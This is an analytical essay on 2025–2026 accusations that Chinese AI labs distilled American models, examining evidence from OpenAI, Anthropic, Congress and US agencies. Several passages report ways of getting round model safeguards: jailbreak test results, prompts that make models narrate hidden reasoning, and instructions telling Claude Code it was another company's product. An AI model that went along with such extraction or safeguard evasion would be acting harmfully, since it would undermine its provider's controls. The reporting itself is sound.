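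The committee was also inconsistent about how serious and certain the charge was. It called the distillation "unlawful" and described it as stealing in its summary, but called it "potential unauthorized distillation" in the heading of the detailed section. The only rules it cited in that section were OpenAI's terms of use. A month later Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make intentional distillation in breach of such terms a crime, a step that would be unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

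The two parties' press releases also differed in how firmly they accused DeepSeek of training its model on unlawfully obtained material. The Republican one, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated this as fact, while the Democratic one, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said it was probably true.

### DeepSeek's answer in *Nature*

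DeepSeek gave its fullest answer that September, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of R1's training, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored each one, mainly by checking the final result. Training then compared each answer's score, rᵢ, with those of the whole group:

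Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so if four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage Aᵢ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The calculation uses no other model's answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This training raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 15.6% to 77.9%.

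R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the engineers began with several thousand examples of clearer reasoning, then used more reinforcement learning and the 800,000 examples they also used to train their small models. *DeepSeek-R1*, the longer version of the paper, explains in an appendix where the first few thousand examples came from. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, and the engineers kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model imitated their edits on others, and DeepSeek's own V3 tidied the results.

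The journal also published the referees' exchanges with the researchers, who said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 from V3's base model, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. In the appendix, DeepSeek denies intentionally adding text generated by OpenAI's models during the "cooldown", the last phase of the base model's training, when developers often use their best data. But it concedes that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly.

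Peer reviewers could check whether the method made sense, but not whether DeepSeek had listed all its data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", as quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. That is a fair description of the algorithms, but not of the data, because DeepSeek released the models and some data samples without the full training set. A critic of the paper called for structured documentation of training data and independent audits in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*.

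### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of still distilling American models, now to train R1's successor, as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI said accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had got round its access restrictions by using third-party routers, which pass on queries and hide who sent them. It added that it "also know[s]" the employees wrote code to collect answers for distillation automatically, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

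OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers, and wrote that it had seen activity from other large Chinese developers, some university laboratories and Russia that was consistent with distillation. In July 2026 it made a similar charge against Moonshot.

The memo was firmer than OpenAI's statement of January 2025, when the company said it was reviewing indications. OpenAI now claimed to know what the code was for, but the public still could not verify the claim. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April 2026 that Anthropic's disclosure was more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's (Toner, 2026).

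John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, treated the accusation as fact. In a statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2026), he said Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

Other advocates cited sources that trace back to OpenAI. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his April 2026 testimony to the committee, Mahmood (2026) wrote that independent reporting had corroborated the charge. He cited a *Wall Street Journal* article about OpenAI's own investigation and Nolan's article about Sacks, who was referring to evidence held by OpenAI. Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also estimated that DeepSeek had taken "a few thousand data samples" in its first attempts, citing DeepSeek's own paper. In that paper,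 DeepSeek mentions thousands of examples but attributes them to R1-Zero.

### Whether both accounts can be true

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because OpenAI describes what people did with its service and DeepSeek describes what it put into R1. DeepSeek's employees could have extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models for an abandoned experiment, or to compare the models, without using it to train R1. The memo's newer allegations concern a later model, which DeepSeek's answer in *Nature* did not cover.

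DeepSeek's denial also does not rule out OpenAI's allegation about grading and filtering. Using an OpenAI model as a judge would have influenced R1 without copying any of that model's reasoning. DeepSeek writes that it used V3 for most of the judging, but it does not name the language model that imitated the annotators' edits. It also does not say who or what labelled the 106,000 examples it used to teach a safety model which answers were acceptable.

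Some of this activity may have been ordinary benchmark testing. DeepSeek reports R1's scores on Arena-Hard, a public test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 grades the answers. Anyone who runs that test sends OpenAI a large batch of automated grading requests. But this would not explain the filtering and rewriting of training data that OpenAI also alleges.

The alleged similarity between the models is harder to assess. R1 could have picked up phrases typical of ChatGPT from AI-written web pages. It is less likely to have picked up habits specific to o1 this way, because o1 had been available for only four months and OpenAI did not show its full reasoning traces. But reinforcement learning can produce similar habits independently. R1-Zero began to write "wait" and recheck its work more often during training, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation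 fits better without seeing the comparison that OpenAI says it made.

If DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers in the steps between R1-Zero and the finished R1, they probably improved R1's manner of answering much more than its mathematics. Those steps raised its score on the AIME mathematics test only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, from 24.7% to 87.6%. OpenAI's answers could have helped R1's reasoning more if they had already entered the base model, and DeepSeek concedes that some entered it through the web.

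The companies' statements conflict directly only if reasoning extracted from OpenAI's models went into R1's training examples. An auditor could test this by searching those examples for answers recorded in OpenAI's logs, but neither company has published the data needed. DeepSeek employees probably broke OpenAI's terms, since OpenAI's description is specific and DeepSeek has not publicly rebutted the part about accounts. The claim that R1 got its reasoning ability from OpenAI is much weaker. R1-Zero's results count against it, and other researchers have since obtained large gains from reinforcement learning without a teacher model.

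### "Sputnik moment", mockery and chip controls

Many American commentators called R1's release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that made Americans fear they had fallen behind in technology. The comparison made sense only if DeepSeek had succeeded through its own engineering. OpenAI's accusation was more comforting to Americans because it implied that DeepSeek's success had depended on American work.

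Some writers then used the accusation to explain DeepSeek's low costs. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the allegation contradicted DeepSeek's reported costs. Distillation could have saved DeepSeek money on experiments and post-training data. But it would have done little to cut the reported $5.6 million, because most of that paid for training on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books. The 800,000 examples later used for R1 contained only about 0.03% as much text.

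Others found the complaint funny because OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's writing without permission, and authors and newspapers were suing it for copyright infringement. "There is no violin small enough for OpenAI," wrote Gizmodo, which also noted that OpenAI had influenced the House committee's report. Even Just Security, which advocates sanctions on DeepSeek, treats hypocrisy as an objection that any serious discussion must answer. The objection is a good reason to have less sympathy for OpenAI, but it isn't evidence about whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

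The accusation was most useful in the debate over chip controls. R1 had seemed to show that a Chinese company could match American ones despite the restrictions. If DeepSeek had done so partly by copying models that American companies had trained on far more chips, supporters of the controls could argue that computing power still mattered and that China had found a way round the rules.

Nvidia disclosed that new limits on selling its H20 chip to China would cost it up to $5.5 billion in the quarter, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). The House committee published its report the next day and recommended controlling the H20. Eight of the ten measures in its first set of recommendations concerned export controls and their enforcement. Only one dealt with distillation, by asking a federal agency to write security standards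 to help AI developers protect their models.

The committee also cited an estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, including about 40,000 H20s and H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules of the time. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek had less need to copy than the claim that its model cost $5.6 million suggested. In April 2026 the committee combined the two charges in a second report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, which it announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

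Critics of the new H20 limits replied that the limits would reduce Nvidia's revenue and encourage China to build faster chips of its own. Chip controls are also an indirect remedy for distillation. They can limit the size of the model a distiller trains and the number of customers it serves, but the distiller needs only accounts and money to collect answers from another company's model.

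## Anthropic's accusations against Chinese labs in 2026

Anthropic gave the public more detail than OpenAI had. In three disclosures in 2026, it named seven Chinese developers and said how many exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) it attributed to most of them. The counts totaled more than 16 million for three labs in February and about 190 million for five labs in September.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites national security as the reason. Chinese labs, students and programmers therefore cannot open accounts under their own names. Resellers known as proxy services sell access to all of them. These resellers open accounts in bulk under false identities and, according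 to Anthropic, often use stolen payment cards or access keys. When Anthropic calls an account "fraudulent", that is a reason to think someone evaded the ban, but not that they were training a model.

### The three disclosures

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges with Claude, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

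Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The committee was about to hold a hearing on AI. Reuters saw the letter, and The Standard (2026) published its report. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. It argued that distillation was helping China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic had not released that model to the public, and in September it reported no attempts to distil it.

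Anthropic published its longest disclosure on 10 September, the same week as a US government advisory on distillation. It is the last chapter of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which otherwise deals mostly with hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons. Anthropic accused seven labs, three of them for the first time: Z.ai; Xiaomi, the phone maker that builds the MiMo models; and SenseTime, best known for face recognition.

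| Disclosure | Lab | Exchanges | What the lab sought | Stated basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive versions of politically sensitive prompts | Shared payment methods and timing; metadata traced to specific researchers |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
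| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product roadmap |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | Claude's capabilities in general | None in Reuters' account |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks | "High confidence" |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning traces; answers to show its own customers | "High confidence" |
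| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning traces; answers to show its own customers | "High confidence" |
| September | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning traces, grading, hacking skills | "High confidence" |
| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Coding sessions, grading | "High confidence" |
| September | SenseTime | No figure | Other people's conversations with Claude, bought from vendors | "High confidence" |
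| September | MiniMax | No figure | Conversations of a reseller's customers | "High confidence"; the reseller sells only American models |

Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. That averages about one every 100 seconds from each account, day and night, which suggests automated collection or many users behind each account.

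The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic does not say why they differ so much. If the June count was complete, Alibaba must have sent more than 120 million exchanges in the following eight weeks, at over three times the earlier daily rate. Otherwise, Anthropic later found traffic that it had missed or had not yet linked to Alibaba.

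The totals overstate the number of answers that could serve as training examples, because Z.ai used Claude to grade answers and tidy its training data, and Alibaba also used it to help write research software. Anthropic's figures for Z.ai are confusing too. It writes that most of Z.ai's 3 million exchanges over ten days were for cleaning, but it counted only 770,609 passing through the tool that cleaned up reasoning traces.

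### Customers' conversations and bought transcripts

In September, Anthropic alleged that some people who paid for a Chinese model got answers from Claude instead. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some Kimi users' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected users who reached its models through coding tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code. It says Xiaomi did not show its users Claude's answers, but saved their conversations with MiMo and replayed them to Claude.

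Real customers' requests are useful for distillation because they cover what people want from a model. They also make the distillation harder to detect, because genuine requests from thousands of customers do not look like the batches of similar prompts that providers watch for.

The relays exposed private data. An engineer who used Kimi to build a system for a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working login details from several firms. DeepSeek passed on login details for a Russian government database. Another Kimi user, who Anthropic believes is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's movements. This data reached an American company that shares its findings with the authorities, which may worry Beijing more than the distillation does. Caixin put the leak of Chinese users'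 data in the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Anthropic is inconsistent about whether customers knew their requests were being rerouted. It says in general that labs did this without users' knowledge or permission, but admits that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

Labs also bought conversations with Claude. Some proxy services save their customers' exchanges and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime trained on transcripts of this kind. It accuses MiniMax of running its own proxy service behind a shell company to collect them, and cites as evidence that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. This is weak evidence, because people in China can buy Chinese models directly, so any reseller there has reason to offer only American ones. Proof that MiniMax owns the shell company would be much stronger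 evidence, but Anthropic neither publishes any nor names the company.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic said in February that it based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Metadata that leads to particular employees is better evidence than a large volume of traffic, but Anthropic published none of the records.

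Anthropic explained its attributions even less in its September report, where it stated "high confidence" without explaining the basis for each lab. In the same report, it published domain names and a network address to help security researchers find a network of fake dating apps run from China, but it published no comparable details for the labs.

The September report contains details that traffic patterns alone could not have revealed. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, the code and information about the training runs passed through Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could see what the lab was doing with Claude's answers. Anthropic does not say how it knows that Alibaba used the transcripts for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it may have found out in a similar way.

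Anthropic may also have attributed some requests to the wrong lab. Some accounts in the pools that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the labs share resellers. It also means that Anthropic could not identify the lab behind a request by its account alone, so it must have sorted the requests some other way.

Outsiders can check a few peripheral facts, such as Xiaomi's free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, which is on public record. Xiaomi extended the trial, and Anthropic suspects it did so to gather prompts, because most of the distillation began as the trial was ending. But companies also extend free trials to win users.

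The allegation about Moonshot's relays is easier to test in principle, because anyone can run the open-weight Kimi models and compare their answers with those from Moonshot's service. A mismatch would be suspicious, but 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that only service records can show which model answered a particular request. The extent of Moonshot's reliance on Claude also depends on what share of its traffic it relayed, which Anthropic does not estimate.

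The US government's advisory is only limited corroboration of Anthropic's account because, according to Caixin Global (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation behind it. The two accounts also differ in emphasis. A White House official said in July that Moonshot developed Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5 (DW, 2026), but the only attempt on Fable that Anthropic described in September was by Z.ai.

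People at several of these labs probably used Claude heavily despite the ban. Anthropic's descriptions are specific, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. The exact counts, and the claims about which models were trained on Claude's answers, come only from Anthropic.

### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic's main public-interest argument is that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards that American companies build around them. In February it wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards" and that open release would multiply the risk. By September it had dropped the qualification and wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer". It added that, in its own research, distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects.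 It published no data from that research.

The argument is plausible given how distillation works. Some of Claude's protection comes from classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, and a student model cannot learn these from Claude's answers. Claude is also trained to refuse such requests, which a student could learn from examples. But a distiller that asks mostly about programming will collect few refusals and can discard those.

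Tests confirm that some Chinese models have weak safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI tried a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, on several models. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison answered 8%. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek had rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It added that a separate filter made its own service safer.

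These results do not show that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek may have put less work into safety training than its American rivals, and a model built without any of Claude's answers would not have Claude's safeguards either. Isolating the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and testing both. Anthropic has not published such a comparison for any of the models it says the labs trained on Claude's answers.

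Chinese developers also install safeguards, though partly for different purposes. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. But users who host an open-weight model can bypass any safeguards, so the danger Anthropic describes comes mainly from releasing capable models openly. Distillation adds to that danger by making the models more capable, so the added risk depends on how much the labs gained from copying.

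Claude's safeguards may still limit what a distiller can learn. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because the safeguards interfered, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. This account makes Anthropic's newest product look good, and only Anthropic can confirm it. But if it is true, providers can keep some dangerous skills out of a distilled model by training their own models to refuse to demonstrate them.

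### The replies from China

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. In July, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese firms had not yet responded to the accusations. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. Moonshot came closest to a denial in July, when it said that Kimi K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture. This does not settle the matter, because a model with an original architecture can still be trained on Claude's answers.

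Chinese officials have responded more fully, but to the US government. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report, the commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral and common technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, and Jacob Klein, its head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models. He objects to competitors using it without permission, because they can shorten their research and then charge less. The ministry did not address false accounts or relayed customer data.

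The best-known Chinese critic of the accusations is Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. In June he told the state-run Global Times that the accusations reflected "technological hegemony anxiety" and compared them to kicking away the ladder (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He said Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Tian offered no evidence about Alibaba's accounts, and he has a connection to the dispute because Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later. His comment is about Anthropic's motive, and Anthropic could be anxious about its lead and still be right about the accounts.

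Tian and others also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, replied to the February accusations by calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". A defender of Anthropic could answer that the authors could sue and received money, whereas Anthropic has little prospect of collecting anything from a company in China. But the settlement makes it harder for Anthropic to present itself as defending other people's intellectual property.

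### What Anthropic gains

Anthropic has long campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back the companies it accuses. It linked its accusations to export policy itself in February, when it wrote that Chinese labs' rapid progress was no evidence against the controls because it depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It added that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls would limit that too. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai draws attention to this link.

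The argument for controls is difficult to disprove because supporters can say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, or blame distillation and ask for stricter controls if the models catch up. Testing it would require an independent measure of how much the labs gained from copying, which a count of exchanges does not provide. The claim about chips is also only partly right, since a lab can collect the answers without the chips.

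Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when news of the Alibaba letter broke. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked how well an American lab could defend its lead against Chinese competitors. She noted that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. The accusation might win Anthropic government protection, but it also gave investors reason to think that rivals could copy part of its product cheaply.

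Washington's concern about Chinese access to Claude did not always help Anthropic. Two days after the letter's date, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic responded by temporarily switching off the models for all customers.

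## The US government's accusations and the Trump–Xi meetings

The Trump administration largely left the public accusations to companies and Congress until April 2026. House members introduced a bill against distillers on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The White House issued a policy memo on 23 April, and the State Department raised the complaint with other governments the next day.

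Some of the language in Congress was already stronger than the language the companies used. On 16 April Mahmood told the House Select Committee that weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors forced China to compete increasingly "through illegitimate means". Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs in February, but it credits them with world-class talent.

### The White House memo of April 2026

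Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the memo, known as NSTM-4. He addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes it as the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

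Kratsios wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he said they used jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He did not name any companies. Anthropic had disclosed a similar number of accounts, about 24,000, two months earlier, so the government may have been repeating the companies' evidence instead of adding its own.

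Kratsios was firmer on X, where he wrote that the United States "has evidence" of campaigns "to steal American AI", according to MeriTalk. An Associated Press report carried by PBS News (2026) said the administration had vowed to crack down on the foreign companies.

The memo committed the government to telling American developers what it knew about distillers and their tactics, helping them coordinate, and working with them on better defences. It promised only to "explore a range of measures" for punishing distillers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper from a think tank that favours intervention, called for specific ways to hold distillers accountable and for a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

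Kratsios also wrote that, as detection improved, developers that built on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models' integrity and reliability, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could stop a distiller from getting more answers, but it would not damage a model it had already trained. The warning makes more sense if providers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, a practice that US agencies recommended in September.

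According to Fudan University, the memo called legitimate distillation an essential part of the AI ecosystem and took a softer line on open-source developers. But Fudan's analysts read the memo's promise to make American AI "broadly accessible to users worldwide" as a plan to keep global access to AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

### The State Department cable

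On 24 April the State Department reportedly instructed American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. The White House had accused unnamed entities in China, but the State Department accused particular companies in its cable to diplomats, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* pointed out.

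Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, and the public evidence against them still came from the American developers. The warning may have been a finding of US intelligence, and a foreign official who heard it from an American diplomat might reasonably have taken it for one.

The cable also had a practical use, because many of the resellers and proxy accounts that distillers rely on are outside China and the United States needs other governments' help to shut them down.

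### The advisory of September 2026

In a June memo, President Trump directed agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

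On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a much more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and CISA helps protect American networks. The agencies issued the accusation as a cybersecurity advisory, which normally tells companies how hackers operate and how to stop them.

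The agencies accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. One of them, the Shanghai start-up StepFun, had not appeared in Anthropic's disclosures.

| Company | Period | American models listed | What the agencies say it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Training data for R1 and V3, including reasoning, legal work and writing |
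| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Software engineering and mathematics, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning traces and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and multi-step tasks, for Step 4 |
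| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning traces |

The agencies describe distillation as an organised operation in which the companies buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They say the companies' software strips identifying data from requests and switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The companies also test the quality of the answers to check whether the provider has begun to interfere with them.

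Some distillers tried to get round the providers' hiding of full reasoning traces by asking a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The reconstruction may differ from the hidden trace, but a student model can still learn from it as a worked solution. The agencies write that MiniMax also put instructions in its prompts telling Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

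### What the agencies' evidence consists of

Some of the advisory comes from the companies' disclosures. For example, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies describe MiniMax redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, a detail Anthropic had published in February.

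Other parts go further. The agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, while Anthropic's figures for Alibaba begin in April 2026. They also state which Chinese models each company trained on the answers, which a provider usually cannot see in its own records. The NSA could have learned this by intercepting the companies' communications. But the agencies do not explain how they know, and their description of each company's activity lists models and skills but includes no account records or sample prompts.

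The lists also contain mistakes. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 and eight months after V3. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out even later. Of the full-size models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

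Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so distilling it would not be unauthorised. It also counts one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies may have copied the names from intercepted files or routing software without checking them. The mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though they do not show that the campaigns were invented.

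### Three inferences in the advisory

The agencies' boldest conclusion, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. A few billion tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used to train a base model, but it is about as many as DeepSeek used to distil its small models from R1. The volume therefore suggests that distillation could have helped a great deal in post-training, but it does not show how much of the finished models' ability came from it. Just Security, which supports sanctions, had noted in its analysis of the White House memo that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The advisory did not publish the evidence that would settle this.

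The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. But they do not estimate that cost, which might be only tens of thousands of dollars for a few billion tokens.

The agencies' third inference is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence assessments "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80%, so if the agencies followed that convention, they saw a 20 to 45% chance that Beijing did not know. Awareness also does not mean that Beijing ordered the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further than the agencies' wording and described the practice as tacitly encouraged by Chinese leaders. Awareness would hardly have been surprising after February 2026, because Anthropic had by then publicly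 accused three of the companies.

### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

The agencies' main recommendations were that American developers look for suspicious accounts and prompts, share information with other providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A provider might vary its style, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or reason in less depth. It would not tell the customer, since a distiller who knew could switch accounts, but the agencies would have providers inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

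This could work better than closing accounts, which distillers quickly replace, and it would make them less sure of the data they had collected. However, customers whom the provider wrongly suspected would unknowingly pay for worse answers, an objection The Next Web also raises. The harm would be small if the provider changed only the style, but a business that relied on shallower reasoning could make expensive mistakes.

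Competition law is an obstacle to sharing information. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who would organise the sharing or what protection the companies would have under that law. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that competition law should not prevent companies from exchanging information about threats. Congress wrote a similar protection into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, an advocacy group, has asked the department and the commission for a comparable statement on distillation.

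Detection would remain difficult even with more sharing. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026). He still thought coordination among the American labs could help, and that the government could organise it.

### The meetings with Xi

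The government made both of its main accusations shortly before President Trump planned to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping. NSTM-4 came out three weeks before a summit planned for 14 May in Beijing, as The Next Web noted at the time, and coincided with DeepSeek's preview of V4. The September advisory came weeks before another planned meeting. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* gave upcoming talks between the two countries on AI security as the probable reason for the advisory's timing.

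A coming summit can make officials hold back as well as speak out. In April Chan suggested that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before his visit, which made the House bill's prospects hard to judge. The administration also reportedly decided against adding DeepSeek to the Entity List because it wanted to avoid tension with Beijing.

The Commerce Department could have listed DeepSeek without any new law, though a listing would not have stopped the company from collecting answers through resellers. By waiting, the administration kept a threat it could use in negotiations. The delay also weakened the memo and the cable, because Chinese companies could see that the government was accusing them without penalizing them.

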